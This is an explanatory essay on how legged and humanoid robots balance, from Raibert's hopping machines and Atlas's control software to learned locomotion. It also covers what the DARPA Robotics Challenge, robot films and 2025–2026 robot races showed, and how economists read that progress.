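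capture point = *x* + *v* × √(*z* ÷ *g*)

With the centre of mass at 1 metre, the square root is about 0.32 seconds. A robot moving at 0.5 metres a second therefore has to step 0.16 metres ahead of its centre of mass. If a push raises its speed to 1 metre a second, the distance doubles to 0.32 metres.

If the slower robot steps only 10 centimetres ahead, its body is still moving at 0.39 metres a second when it passes over the foot, so it has to take another step. If it steps 22 centimetres ahead, its body stops about 15 centimetres short of the foot and falls back. To walk at a steady speed, a robot steps short of the capture point every time.

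All this assumes that the foot lands instantly, but a leg takes time to swing, and meanwhile the body keeps accelerating and the capture point moves farther away. Suppose a robot standing with its weight over its ankle is pushed, starts moving at 0.5 metres a second and needs 0.3 seconds to swing its leg. If the ground's force on the robot stays under the ankle, the foot must land 0.41 metres ahead of the ankle, compared with 0.16 metres if it could land instantly. If the robot immediately shifts that force to its toes, 12 centimetres forward, the distance is only 0.22 metres. Honda's toe correction and a quick step therefore work better together than either would alone. If the push gives the robot a speed of no more than about 0.38 metres a second, pressing with the toes is enough and the robot needn't step.

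No walker could state this formula, but engineers could get it from physics.

### Raibert's hopping machines

Raibert had found a similar rule twenty years earlier, with machines that could not stand still. In the early 1980s, at Carnegie Mellon, he built a robot that hopped like a kangaroo on one springy leg. Using a single leg meant that the robot had to balance actively, and it let him postpone the problem of coordinating several legs. The robot could move only within a vertical plane, and a cable connected it to its power supply and computer.

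Raibert was surprised at how simple the control program could be. It had three parts that worked independently. The first kept the machine bouncing to the right height by adding a thrust with the leg on every hop. The second kept the body upright by twisting it against the leg at the hip while the foot was on the ground. The third controlled forward speed by choosing where the foot landed.

To keep a steady speed, the program placed the foot ahead of the hip by half the distance the body would travel while the foot was down. If the body moves at 2 metres a second and the foot stays down for 0.2 seconds, the body travels 0.4 metres, so the foot lands 0.2 metres ahead. The body then spends half of that time behind the foot, slowing down, and half in front of it, speeding up, and the two effects cancel. The program placed the foot further back to speed up and further forward to slow down.

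The first machine reached 2.6 miles an hour and jumped over small obstacles. In 1983 a version that could fall in any direction hopped around the laboratory without support at up to 4.8 miles an hour. Raibert's group then used the program on machines with more legs. A running biped has only one foot on the ground at a time, so the one-legged program could control each leg in turn. A two-legged machine confined to a plane ran at 9.5 miles an hour this way. A trotting four-legged machine moves its legs in diagonal pairs, so the group made each pair act like a single leg, and the same program worked.

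The control computer, which was ordinary laboratory equipment by 1986, read the sensors and recalculated every 8 milliseconds. Computing power was therefore a much smaller obstacle to running than it had been to Moravec's Cart. Raibert's robots also needed almost no perception, which Moravec's paradox groups with movement. They ran on flat floors and measured only their own bodies and contact with the ground.

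### From BigDog to Atlas

Raibert went on to found Boston Dynamics, which in the 2000s built BigDog, a four-legged robot for carrying soldiers' supplies over rough ground. The company started on humanoids in 2008, according to *The PETMAN and Atlas Robots at Boston Dynamics* (Nelson, Saunders and Playter, 2019). The US Army wanted a robot that could test chemical protection suits by moving like a soldier inside them. The resulting robot, PETMAN, shared much of its hardware with BigDog. IEEE Spectrum reported that the first prototype walked heel-to-toe on a treadmill at 3.2 miles an hour, well above ASIMO's top walking speed. PETMAN later reached 4.4 miles an hour and kept its balance when someone pushed it. It then evolved into three versions of Atlas.

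All these machines had hydraulic joints, like those in the arm of a digger. A pump keeps oil under pressure, and an electrically controlled valve lets the oil into one side or the other of a piston. One pump can serve every joint, so the joints can be small yet strong enough to swing a leg quickly or absorb a hard landing. Raibert told IEEE Spectrum that fitting such a system into a body the size of a person was the hardest part of building PETMAN.

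Raibert's way of balancing also worked without hydraulics. *Design, Control and Energy Minimization Strategies for a Legged Robot*, a thesis from McGill University in Montreal, describes a 15-kilogram hopping robot with two low-power electric motors. Its control program borrowed heavily from Raibert's, and only the part that set the hopping height had to change. The robot ran stably at 1.2 metres a second. Hydraulics gave Atlas the power for big jumps, but in 2024 Boston Dynamics replaced that version with an electric one.

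### How Atlas chose its steps

The version of Atlas that university teams received in 2013 for a DARPA contest stood 188 centimetres tall, weighed 155 kilograms and had 28 powered joints. A cable supplied it with electricity and cooling water. *Optimization-based Locomotion Planning, Estimation, and Control Design for the Atlas Humanoid Robot* (Kuindersma, Deits and colleagues, 2015) describes an MIT team's software for the robot in detail.

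The first job was to choose footholds. A lidar on the robot's head scanned the ground, and the software excluded anything too steep. A human operator clicked on surfaces that looked good to walk on, and the program grew each click into the largest simple flat region it could find without obstacles. It then solved an optimisation problem to decide how many steps to take, where each should go and which region it belonged to. This meant searching for the plan with the best score among those that met a list of conditions, including that each step be within reach of the one before.

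Next, the software planned a path for the zero moment point through these footsteps and used the pendulum model to calculate how the body should move. The model gives an ideal acceleration for the centre of mass, but a real robot may be unable to produce it, for example because a knee motor is too weak or the foot would slip.

At every instant, the software solved a second optimisation problem for the whole body. It looked for the joint movements and ground forces that came closest to the pendulum's ideal motion. These had to obey the robot's full equations of motion, stay within the strength of each joint, and push on the ground without exceeding the available friction. With both feet on the ground, the software had to find 90 numbers that met 142 conditions.

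Solving such a problem from scratch each time would take too long, but a robot's situation hardly changes in a thousandth of a second. If the left knee was at its limit a moment ago, it probably still is. The program therefore assumed that the same limits applied as before, solved the much easier problem that remained, and checked the assumption, which was nearly always right the first time. Solving the problem took about 0.2 milliseconds, or 1 millisecond including preparation, and the whole controller ran about 800 times a second.

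This let Atlas take 70-centimetre steps and walk at 0.40 metres a second, compared with 0.03 for the nearly static walking program that came with it. Both feet were on the ground for a tenth of a second in each step, and for the rest the robot balanced on one foot while its weight moved. Kuindersma and colleagues acknowledged that this was still slow for a person. Running and jumping worked only in simulation.

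Much of the difficulty was in measuring the body's speed, which the capture point depends on. Atlas had no sensor that measured the speed of its joints, and estimates from the raw leg positions scattered by 7.6 centimetres a second even when the robot stood still. By the pendulum formula, that error misplaces the capture point by more than 2 centimetres. The team combined the leg positions with readings from a motion sensor in the pelvis, using the same kind of Kalman filter that locates a self-driving car, and reduced the scatter to 1.4 centimetres a second. They also had to filter out the hydraulic pump's 85-hertz vibration, which shook the motion sensor.

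The robot's estimate of its position also drifted, by more than a centimetre a step without lidar. In one test, Atlas had to climb six steps of cinder blocks using a fixed plan. When it estimated its position from its legs and motion sensor alone, it reached the fourth step before its trailing foot hit the edge of a block and it fell. When the software also matched lidar scans to a map the robot had made beforehand, Atlas reached the top.

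### How Atlas did a backflip

Once both feet are off the ground, a robot cannot change the path of its centre of mass, so it has to leave the ground with the right speed and spin. If it rises half a metre, it has about 0.64 seconds in the air and must rotate at 560 degrees a second to complete one turn. If it rotates 5 per cent too slowly, it lands 18 degrees short.

Planning such a movement takes a lot of calculation, because the program has to consider the forces and the body's shape at every moment together. The MIT team's computer took two and a half minutes to plan half a running stride and about ten minutes to plan a jump off a cinder block, so it could not plan these movements while the robot was in the air.

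Boston Dynamics therefore did part of the work before a routine, when engineers used optimisation to create a library of template movements, such as a jump, a vault or a backflip, that respected the limits of the joints. During the routine, software chose the template that best fitted the obstacle ahead and adjusted it. The company's engineers explained in 2021 that the adjusting program used model-predictive control. It used a model of the robot's physics to predict what would happen over the next few moments, searched for the actions with the best predicted result, started to carry them out, and then repeated the process with new measurements.

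The method copes with small surprises, such as a slipping foot. It also needs fewer templates, since jumping off a 52-centimetre platform is not very different from jumping off a 40-centimetre one. Because the prediction extends past the end of the current movement, the program can prepare for a backflip while the robot is still landing from a jump. However, the engineers said it could not go from a fast forward jog straight into a backflip.

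Scott Kuindersma, the leader of the Atlas team, told Boston Dynamics' blog that the robot's earlier routines involved no perception of its surroundings. In those routines, the robot repeated a fixed sequence while its control program adjusted its balance and posture. By 2021 a depth camera was measuring the obstacles 15 times a second, but the engineers still gave the robot a rough map and a list of which stunt to do where. If someone moved a box half a metre to one side, the robot would find it and jump on it, but if they moved it much further, the robot would stop.

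The robot's body was sometimes a bigger problem than its program. People find vaulting over a low beam easier than doing a backflip, but Atlas got the vault right only about half the time during filming. It had no spine or shoulder blades, a heavy torso and fairly weak arms.

In these routines the predicting program treated the robot as little more than a single mass with a certain resistance to turning. By 2023 it modelled every joint, so it could make the robot pull in its arms and legs to spin faster and spread them to slow down for landing, as a figure skater does. It also modelled any object the robot carried. When Boston Dynamics had Atlas pick up a 7.5-kilogram plank and jump with it, the program could allow for the plank's weight before the plank began to pull on the robot.

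All of these movements, like the walking of ASIMO and PETMAN, came from calculation. People worked out the equations, chose the stunts and wrote the scoring rules, and no neural network decided how the robot should keep its balance.

### Training in simulation

Calculation works well when the model is accurate. It works less well when a foot lands on loose gravel or an unseen kerb, because the program has to detect or estimate which parts of the robot are touching what. Each new movement also takes engineers a lot of work.

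In learned control, a neural network receives the robot's joint angles and speeds, the tilt of its body and a command such as "walk forward at 1 metre a second". It outputs a target angle for each joint, typically about 50 times a second, and the motors move the joints toward those angles. At first the outputs are random and the robot falls over. A training program awards points for following the command and deducts them for falling, wasting energy or jerking, and adjusts the network to make higher-scoring actions more likely. This takes the equivalent of months or years of practice. A real robot would break long before then, so researchers run the training in a physics simulator. In 2021 a group from ETH Zurich and Nvidia simulated thousands of four-legged robots at once on a single graphics processor and trained a network to walk on flat ground in under four minutes.

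A simulator never matches the real world exactly, and a network can come to rely on details that exist only in simulation, such as floors that always grip. Researchers deal with this by randomising the physics. In one simulated attempt the floor is slippery, in another the robot's trunk is 10 per cent heavier or its motors respond late, and the robot may be shoved at any time. A network that keeps the robot upright in all these conditions has a good chance of doing the same for the real robot, whose properties should lie somewhere in the range. If the range is too wide, however, the network learns a stiff, cautious walk that is no better than tolerable in any conditions.

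An influential demonstration in 2019 used ANYmal, a four-legged robot from ETH Zurich. Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues found that its motors were the hardest part to simulate, because springs, friction and electronics all affect how a joint responds. They recorded the real motors for less than four minutes, trained a small neural network to imitate them and put it inside the simulator. They also varied the simulated robot's weight and proportions. Training in this simulator enabled the real ANYmal to run 25 per cent faster than its previous record and to get back on its feet after a fall.

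Balancing on two legs is harder than on four because a biped spends most of each step on one foot. In 2021 researchers at Oregon State University trained a neural network on simulated stairs of random sizes to control Cassie, a robot that is little more than a pair of birdlike legs. The real Cassie then climbed and descended stairs without a camera. It could detect a step only when a foot touched down earlier or later than it would have on flat ground.

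Nobody programmed the capture point into Cassie's network, but the network still had to place the robot's feet roughly where the physics of a falling pendulum requires, or the robot would have fallen. Learned control also depends on a physical model, because the simulator contains the equations of motion. It uses this model during training instead of during the walk, so the robot has very little to calculate while moving. But engineers lose the explicit limits on friction and joint strength that they could read and change in the MIT program.

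### Learned humanoids

In 2023 Ilija Radosavovic and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, applied the method to Digit, a full-sized humanoid. Their network took in the robot's recent movements and their results, which they expected to reveal what kind of ground the robot was on. A foot that keeps sliding, for example, suggests a slippery floor. They trained the network entirely in simulation with randomised physics, then ran it on the real robot without further training. The robot walked on pavements, grass and running tracks, and the researchers reported no falls in a week of outdoor testing.

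Researchers then applied learning to the acrobatics that had made Atlas famous. They recorded a person's movement, fitted it to the robot's body, and rewarded the network for imitating it without falling, instead of having engineers optimise a template. In 2025 a team from Carnegie Mellon and Nvidia did this with a small humanoid, the Unitree G1. Fast jumps and turns exposed errors in the simulator that walking had not, so the team recorded what the real robot did, trained a second network to correct the simulator, and continued training the original network in the corrected simulator. The G1 then performed athletes' leaps and celebrations. Later that year a group including researchers from Berkeley and Stanford had a G1 do cartwheels and spinning jumps.

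Boston Dynamics changed methods as well. In March 2025 it showed the electric Atlas running, crawling and doing a cartwheel using networks trained by trial and error in simulation, partly from recordings of people. It developed the networks with a research institute that Raibert leads. The software that kept this Atlas upright had very little in common with the software in the Atlas that did backflips in the 2010s.

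Other work on Atlas combined the two methods. In August 2025 the company and the Toyota Research Institute announced a project, led by Kuindersma and his former MIT colleague Russ Tedrake, in which a large network learned whole-body tasks from human demonstrations. Operators gave these demonstrations by steering the robot through a virtual-reality headset while a model-predictive controller kept it balanced, so the examples the network learned from already included the controller's balancing.

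## What did robot contests and videos prove?

Engineers can describe exactly how their robots balanced, but outsiders have had trouble learning how reliably they did it. Most people saw the robots in short films that the makers had edited, or at public events where each robot had one or two chances. A film or a race is evidence, like a small experiment, but its value depends on what the robot had to do, in what conditions, how many attempts it needed and how much people helped. Films seldom include all of this information. The fullest account from the 2010s comes from a contest in which most of the robots did badly.

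### Eight tasks in an hour

After the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima in Japan, DARPA, the agency behind the desert and city races for cars, set up a contest for robots that could work in places too dangerous for people. The finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge took place in Pomona, California, on 5 and 6 June 2015, with a first prize of $2 million. Twenty-three teams competed. Each team could make one run of up to an hour each day, and its better run counted.

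The robot had to drive a small off-road vehicle past barriers, get out, go through a door, turn a valve and cut a hole in a wall with a drill. Next came a surprise task, which in the winning run was moving a plug from one socket to another. The robot then crossed either debris or tilted cinder blocks and climbed a flight of stairs. Each task was worth one point. According to IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Robotics Challenge*, Gill Pratt, who ran the contest for DARPA, compared the hour with the roughly five minutes a person would need.

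People operated the robots remotely, and the rules DARPA published beforehand called for degraded communications. Operators had a full connection in some zones, but elsewhere they could count on only 9,600 bits a second, at which a one-megabyte photograph takes about 14 minutes to arrive. They could not steer every joint while watching live video over that link, so the robot had to do part of the work itself.

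*What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues from one of the competing teams, describes how the work was divided between operator and robot. They asked the other teams to report what had gone wrong and checked the answers against video. Most teams had divided the work in much the same way. The operator marked an object, such as the valve, in a camera image or laser scan. Software often refined the object's position and size, then planned and carried out the movement. The robot kept its balance without help, but the operator could correct where it was about to step.

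No robot completed a whole task without an operator, and none worked entirely by remote control. Atkeson and colleagues thought the most anyone could have expected was a robot that could carry out an instruction such as "turn valve 204", using a map of the building and a library of ways to turn valves. None could do that. The teams knew the type of door handle and the model of vehicle in advance, so most programmed a single plan for each task.

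### Why the winner had wheels on its knees

The winner was DRC-HUBO, a humanoid from the Korean university KAIST. Its designer, Jun Ho Oh, told IEEE Spectrum that walking on two legs was not yet stable: "One single thing goes wrong, the result is catastrophic." He wanted a human shape, because the course was built for people, but with less risk of falling, so he put motorised wheels on the robot's knees and small casters on its feet. Kneeling gave it a low centre of gravity and a wide base, so it could roll about and use its arms without balancing on its feet.

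DRC-HUBO drove the vehicle through the course in just over a minute, working the accelerator with a pair of levers the team had installed. It got out by pulling itself up on the frame and making a more or less controlled fall. It opened the door in less than two minutes and turned the valve in about three, both on its knees. It crossed the debris by turning its upper body around and driving feet first, like a bulldozer. It stood up to reach the plug and again for the stairs, which it climbed backwards so that its knees would not block its cameras' view of its feet.

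The whole run took 44 minutes and 28 seconds. Cutting the wall took about 11 minutes and the plug task took 13 and a half, so the two tasks that needed the most careful use of the hands took more than half the time. At one point the robot pushed the plug at the wall and missed the socket.

The KAIST team had practised for over a month in a car park, without safety cables, in strong sun and wind. It had completed all the tasks there in about 30 minutes on average, both walking and kneeling, and the winning run took almost 50% longer.

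Two other teams scored all eight points. The Florida institute IHMC finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds with one of several Atlas robots in the contest. Carnegie Mellon's CHIMP, which had four limbs and tank-like tracks, took 55 minutes and 15 seconds (leading scores from Gizmag). Scores dropped quickly below them. Nineteen teams scored, and ten got more than half the points, according to Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* (2015).

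So a robot and its operators could complete the whole course. IHMC's result matters as much as KAIST's here because its robot did it on two legs, though it finished in only one of its two runs.

### The falls

Popular Science's *Robots Walking, Robots Toppling, and other Photos from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* recorded that IHMC's Atlas fell twice on the first day. Another Atlas fell while getting out of its vehicle and leaked hydraulic fluid. A Japanese team took its robot away on a stretcher. Most of the humanoids fell, and no two-legged robot that fell got up again. CHIMP was the only robot in the contest to get up after a fall. A compilation of the falls was watched by 1.4 million people in its first month.

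The falls were worse than earlier results had suggested, partly because tethers had caught the robots at the trials in December 2013. Robohub pointed out the tethers at the time.

Atkeson and colleagues found that operators caused much of the trouble. Each of the top six teams made at least one serious operator error that led to a fall, a long delay or a failed task. Software bugs hurt three of the strongest Atlas teams, although all three had tested their robots extensively on replicas of the course. KAIST had problems because the drill bit was slightly longer than the one it had practised with. Another robot's estimate of the ground height was off by four centimetres, and it fell as it came off the cinder blocks. The hardware was fragile too. The Atlas used by Atkeson's team ran for hours, or days at most, between breakdowns, and its two forearms seldom worked at the same time.

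Atkeson and colleagues found no evidence that any robot fell because it was moving fast. The robots were too slow for momentum to matter much, so the finals tested dynamic balance less than the falls might suggest. The researchers suspected that walking faster would sometimes have been easier, just as a bicycle is easier to ride at speed. A slow walker spends a long time on one foot and has to control exactly where the ground pushes on its sole, while a faster one can correct an error with its next step.

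The robots also tended to push themselves over, for example by leaning too hard on a drill, and the authors thought their field had spent too much effort on recovery from outside shoves. Their software estimated the forces on the robot and used them to correct its capture point. When the corrected point moved too far, the robot froze and a person took over. This stopped the robot from toppling during the drill task, and it needed no physical rescue in either run. The caution took time, though, and the first run ended about 30 seconds before the limit.

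They concluded that robotics had produced many convincing videos, but that most robots, even older and well-tested designs, performed poorly when researchers did not control the test. At the rehearsal for the finals, where DARPA did not allow safety ropes, their team and IHMC skipped most of the tasks because they expected a fall to wreck the robot. The paper relies on what teams chose to report about themselves, and teams have an interest in blaming a tired operator instead of their design. But it includes much that embarrasses its own authors, and the videos confirm the falls.

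### Atlas on film

In the following years Boston Dynamics released videos in which its robot Atlas appeared far more capable than the robots at the finals. In 2016 a redesigned Atlas walked through snow, picked up boxes and got up after a fall, which no biped had done at the finals the year before. When an employee shoved it with a hockey stick, it stepped to recover its balance. In late 2017 it jumped between boxes and did a backflip. A year later it leapt over a log and up a set of tall steps. An IEEE Spectrum reporter recalled in *Boston Dynamics' Atlas Robot Shows Off Parkour Skills* that he at first took the backflip for computer animation.

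The backflips were real, and Boston Dynamics was fairly open about the failures. Digital Trends noted that the 2017 film ends with an attempt that went wrong. Its article *Boston Dynamics shows off Atlas robot doing parkour in new video* reported the company's own figure of about 80 per cent success for a gymnastic routine in 2019. That is a good rate for a research robot trying somersaults, but a factory robot that fell on one trip in five would be useless.

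The most detailed account concerns the 2021 parkour film, in which two Atlas robots ran, jumped and flipped through an indoor course that Boston Dynamics had built at its headquarters. Engineers had worked on the routine for months but first ran the two robots together only two weeks before filming. On the day, the robots repeated the course while engineers made changes between takes. After one almost perfect run, a robot stumbled during a celebratory arm pump that the team had never tried straight after a backflip, so they replaced it with a gesture they had already tested. The account does not give the total number of takes.

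Ben Stephens, who led the work on control, explained that every movement had a small chance of failing and that over almost 90 seconds those chances add up. Suppose a routine has 20 movements and the robot gets each one right 97 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, it completes the whole routine in about 54 per cent of its attempts (0.97²⁰).

A success rate of 54 per cent is poor for a working machine, but it is enough to make a film, because the chance of at least one clean run in four takes is 96 per cent. A robot that succeeded once in five attempts on average would have an 89 per cent chance of a clean run within ten takes. A robot with almost any success rate above zero could therefore produce a perfect film, so viewers cannot work out the rate from the film.

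The Atlas films and the DARPA finals measured different things. Engineers chose the course, the routine and the take for the films, whereas DARPA chose the course and the day for the finals and gave each team two tries. Choosing the best take is not deception, since the run did happen. But both the robots and the test changed between 2015 and 2021, so the contrast between the blooper reel and the parkour film exaggerates how much more dependable the robots had become. For example, the shove with the hockey stick showed that Atlas could take a step to recover from a push, but pushes had not been the main reason that robots fell in 2015.

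Scott Kuindersma, who led the Atlas team, said "there are many important problems that parkour doesn't force you to address" and described the work as a foundation for later research.

### Racing against people

Races are harder to stage-manage than videos, because they are timed in public and a team cannot pick its best attempt afterwards. In April 2025, Beijing's E-Town economic zone held a half-marathon for humanoid robots alongside one for people. Of the 21 robots that started, six finished (Mukherjee 2026, *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*). The winner, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds, more than an hour and a half longer than the fastest man. The robots had their own lane, and operators had to guide them throughout the race (闫 2026, *Showcasing Chinese technological speed*). Smithsonian magazine reported that some robots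 fell repeatedly, some robots' heads came off, and one spun out of control and took its operator down with it.

A year later more than 100 teams entered. On 19 April 2026 Lightning, a robot from the phone maker Honor, finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, navigating by itself. The human record, which Jacob Kiplimo had set in Lisbon the month before, was 57 minutes and 20 seconds. Lightning averaged about 25 kilometres an hour, compared with 8 for the 2025 winner.

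About 40 per cent of the entrants navigated autonomously, and people steered the rest by remote control. A second Honor robot, under remote control, was the fastest, at 48 minutes and 19 seconds (Mint's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, posts time faster than human world record* (2026)). It did not win, because the organisers multiplied the times of remotely controlled robots by 1.2, which raised its time to 57:59. It was only about two minutes quicker than the autonomous winner over 21 kilometres, so on this course at least, steering was no longer the main difficulty.

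The rules still left a lot of room for help. Lightning hit a barricade near the finish and fell, and staff had to attend to it before it could cross the line (ECNS, *Honor robots claim top 3 spots at Beijing half-marathon*, 2026). Other teams lifted fallen robots off the tarmac, and one robot was carried off on a stretcher (BGR, *A Humanoid Robot From China Beat The World's Half-Marathon Record*, 2026). Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist who was among the first to describe what became known as Moravec's paradox, objected that the route was mapped beforehand and asked how many people and vehicles had followed each robot (SlashGear, *A Humanoid Robot Raced In The Beijing Half Marathon*).

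Google's early self-driving cars also depended on maps made in advance, but they still drove themselves. Brooks's question about the support staff is a more serious objection, because a person who needed others to pick them up would not get credit for the same kind of run. A robot and its crew achieved the time of 50:26 together. Still, no legged robot of the 2010s could have come near that time, however many helpers it had. The robot also kept up its pace over 21 kilometres of road, which is long enough for overheating, flat batteries or worn joints to stop a machine, while the Atlas films lasted a minute or two.

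In August 2026 Beijing hosted the second World Humanoid Robot Games, with 2,056 robots from 666 teams. Tiangong Ultra had won the 100 metres in 21.50 seconds at the first games in 2025. This time it ran 9.39 seconds in a heat, faster than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58. It then ran 8.86 and won the final in 8.64 (Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026)). Robots also beat the human marks for 400 and 1,500 metres and for a standing high jump.

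*The humanoid robot ‘Olympics’ is as ridiculous as it is impressive* (Randolph, 2026) reports that most of the robot sprinters on the opening day ran into the padded wall beyond the finish line, and one caught fire. The crashes are weaker evidence of clumsiness than they look, because the organisers had put the wall only several metres past the line. To stop within five metres from 12 metres a second, a runner would have to slow down at about one and a half times the acceleration of gravity, which no human sprinter could do. The crashes do show that the teams had built and trained their robots to reach the line as fast as possible. Honor had lengthened Lightning's legs by 10 centimetres for the games (The Indian Express, *Faster than Usain Bolt*, 2026).

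Other events at the games were more like DARPA's. Of the 51 contests, 21 took place in simulated factories, restaurants, offices and emergencies, and one of those 21 required a robot to connect a cable (*Robots can outrun humans, but can they plug in a cable?*, The Straits Times, 2026). DRC-HUBO took 13 and a half minutes to do a similar job in 2015.

### How many successes are enough?

One success proves that a feat is possible with the machines of the day, even if nobody knows how often they could repeat it. This matters a lot when people have doubted the feat. Alan Fern, a computer scientist at Oregon State University who works on legged robots, told CNN that he would have bet against any robot finishing the 2025 half-marathon, but six did.

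Showing that a robot is reliable takes far more evidence than any contest or film provides. In an interview for Centrum.cz's *Překonal lidský rekord a vzápětí se rozbil* (2026), Dipam Patel, a doctoral student at Purdue University, suggested having robots run the same race ten times in a row. A robot that succeeded only 74 per cent of the time would still complete all ten runs about one time in twenty. To show with the same confidence that a robot succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, a team would need about 3,000 successes in a row. Wan Bin, operations chief at the robot maker Keenon, said in August 2026 that getting a robot to do 50 or even 80 per cent of a task was fairly easy, and that reaching 99.9 per cent was the real test (Realtid's *Trots bakåtvolter och kung fu* (2026)).

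The Stanford team used a better measure for its desert car, the average distance between failures. The nearest equivalents for walking robots are Boston Dynamics' figure of 80 per cent and the half-marathon's six finishers out of 21.

Success in one set of conditions is also weak evidence of success in others. Someone who can run a half-marathon can almost certainly also stop, climb over a fence and find the way home, because one body and one brain do all of these things. Brooks said that people who see a robot do one thing well mistakenly credit it with the same general competence. This is a mistake because engineers can build a robot for that one task. Patel noted that some companies at the games brought one robot for running and another for fighting or handling objects. The tennis match at the games was better evidence that a robot could handle varied conditions, because the robot rallied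 with a human opponent whose shots it could not have rehearsed.

Running and flipping also barely use the hands. Wai-keung Fung, a robotics lecturer at Cardiff Metropolitan University, contrasted a running track, where the finish line does not move, with a basket of laundry, where every shirt lies differently and changes shape when the robot picks it up (*Humanoid robots can sprint and box*, 2026). In the same summer as the sprint records, the president of the electronics company Xiaomi described the humanoids being tested in its car factory as interns. Two of them had completed 90 per cent of a job in three hours, and people had to help with the rest.

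## What did people conclude from these machines at the time?

Google announced its self-driving cars in October 2010. Within a year, the MIT economists Brynjolfsson and McAfee had made them a leading example in *Race Against the Machine* (2011), a book about the future of work. They argued that computers were starting to do things only people could do before, and that surprising advances like these would come faster and faster. They developed the argument in a longer book, *The Second Machine Age* (2014). Other economists used the cars as evidence when estimating how many jobs machines could take, and a few writers connected them with the prospect of machines as intelligent as people.

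### The second half of the chessboard

In 2004 Levy and Murnane gave driving in traffic as an example of work that computers could not easily take over. Brynjolfsson and McAfee noted that Google's cars were doing it six years later. In the chapter that WBUR reprints, they agreed that the task was enormously difficult, but wrote that the challenge "has largely been met". They also gave two examples from early 2011. IBM's Watson computer beat the two best human players of the television quiz Jeopardy!, and a program called GeoFluent translated customer-service chats well enough that about 90 per cent of users at one company found the results useful. Brynjolfsson and McAfee attributed all three advances to the steady doubling of computing power.

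Brynjolfsson and McAfee explained these advances with an old story about rice. The inventor of chess asks a ruler for one grain on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on. The first 32 squares take about 4 billion grains, roughly the harvest of one large field. All 64 take 2⁶⁴ − 1 grains, a pile bigger than Mount Everest. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had used the story in 2000 to show that steady doubling looks unremarkable for a long time and then produces surprisingly large numbers. Brynjolfsson and McAfee asked when computing had finished the first half of the board.

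They counted from 1958, the year in which the US Bureau of Economic Analysis added information technology to its categories of business investment, and took 18 months as the doubling time:

32 doublings × 1.5 years = 48 years

1958 + 48 = 2006

In *Race Against the Machine* (2011), Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee compared the growth of computing power to the fable in which grains of rice double on each square of a chessboard and the amounts become enormous in the second half. They estimated that computing had entered the second half around 2006, though they acknowledged that nobody could date this precisely. They saw the Google car and Watson as among the first products of that half and expected more startling ones to follow.

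The arithmetic is right, but the answer depends heavily on the assumed starting year and doubling time. The starting year comes from an agency's change to its accounts, which has no particular connection with what computers can do. Gordon Moore originally observed in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip doubled every 12 months, and people now often quote two years. The table gives the year of the 32nd doubling for three starting points: the beginning of the computer age in 1945, the year Brynjolfsson and McAfee chose, and the year of Moore's article.

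| Start | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 1977 | 1993 | 2009 |
| 1958 | 1990 | 2006 | 2022 |
| 1965 | 1997 | 2013 | 2029 |

Another popular book of the period gave a different count from the same starting year. The blog post *rise of the robots* (2019), which reprints a passage from Martin Ford's book of that name, gives about 27 doublings since the integrated circuit was invented in 1958. That fits a doubling time of roughly two years, and it would put computing several squares short of the halfway line when Google made its announcement.

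Measured costs give a third date for the 32nd doubling since 1958, about 1992. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne cite the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the cost of a computation fell by an average of 37 per cent a year between 1945 and 1980, and by 64 per cent a year in the 1980s and 1990s. The first rate halves the cost every 18 months, as Brynjolfsson and McAfee assumed, and the second halves it about every eight months.

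A worse problem than the uncertain date is that nothing special happens at the 32nd doubling. Every square holds one grain more than all the earlier squares together, so someone in 1970 could have said just as correctly that the next doubling would outweigh everything before it. The halfway line matters in the story because the ruler can supply a field of rice but not a mountain. A similar claim about driving would need an estimate of how much computing a self-driving car requires. Dickmanns had reported a rough one in 2002, which pointed to about 2010 at the earliest. The chessboard argument gives the same date for every task, although computers had mastered chess years before 2006 and still could not fold laundry years after.

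### Does computing power measure skill?

Brynjolfsson and McAfee themselves cited evidence that gains in computing came from more than hardware. The computer scientist Martin Grötschel had found that computers solved a standard optimisation problem 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000. The processor gain amounts to about ten doublings in 15 years, or one every 18 months. The algorithms added more than 15 further doublings, which the chessboard comparison omits if it counts only hardware.

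In the desert races, too, driving improved much faster than computing power. If computing power doubled every 18 months, it would have roughly doubled in the 19 months between the first race and the second, while the longest distance any vehicle covered grew almost eighteenfold. In seven months of testing, Stanley's distance between failures grew about twentyfold, while computers would have become only about 30 per cent faster.

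Computing power mattered, since no amount of testing would have got Moravec's Cart round a city with the computing power it had. But computing power is better seen as a requirement for driving than as a measure of how well a machine drives. Once there is enough, progress depends on sensors, data, algorithms and testing, and none of these is known to double at regular intervals.

### A ride in the car

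Brynjolfsson and McAfee visited the laboratories and rode in Google's car for *The Second Machine Age*. *Moore's Law is still changing everything*, a review of the book in strategy+business, reports that they admitted they had agreed with the sceptics in 2004 and blamed the mistake on people's poor grasp of sustained exponential growth. Prospect magazine quotes them as saying that robotics and AI had been "laughably bad" until a few years earlier and then "suddenly got very good".

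In *Will They Take Our Jobs?*, a 2015 interview published by Mangu-Ward, McAfee described his ride in a self-driving car. He was terrified when the driver pressed a red button and took his hands off the wheel, then fascinated, and soon bored, because the car kept to its lane at 55 miles an hour and obeyed every rule. He meant this as high praise. But he was describing highway driving, which Dickmanns's cars had managed two decades earlier, and a person was ready to take over. The ride was therefore weak evidence of how the car would handle left turns in a city.

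Brynjolfsson and McAfee's other main example from robotics was Baxter, a two-armed factory robot that could repeat a movement after a worker had guided its arms through it. They thought that robots like this were "making inroads" against Moravec's paradox. This was generous, since *The Future of Employment*, which was also enthusiastic about Baxter, describes it as limited to simple operations such as picking things up and moving them.

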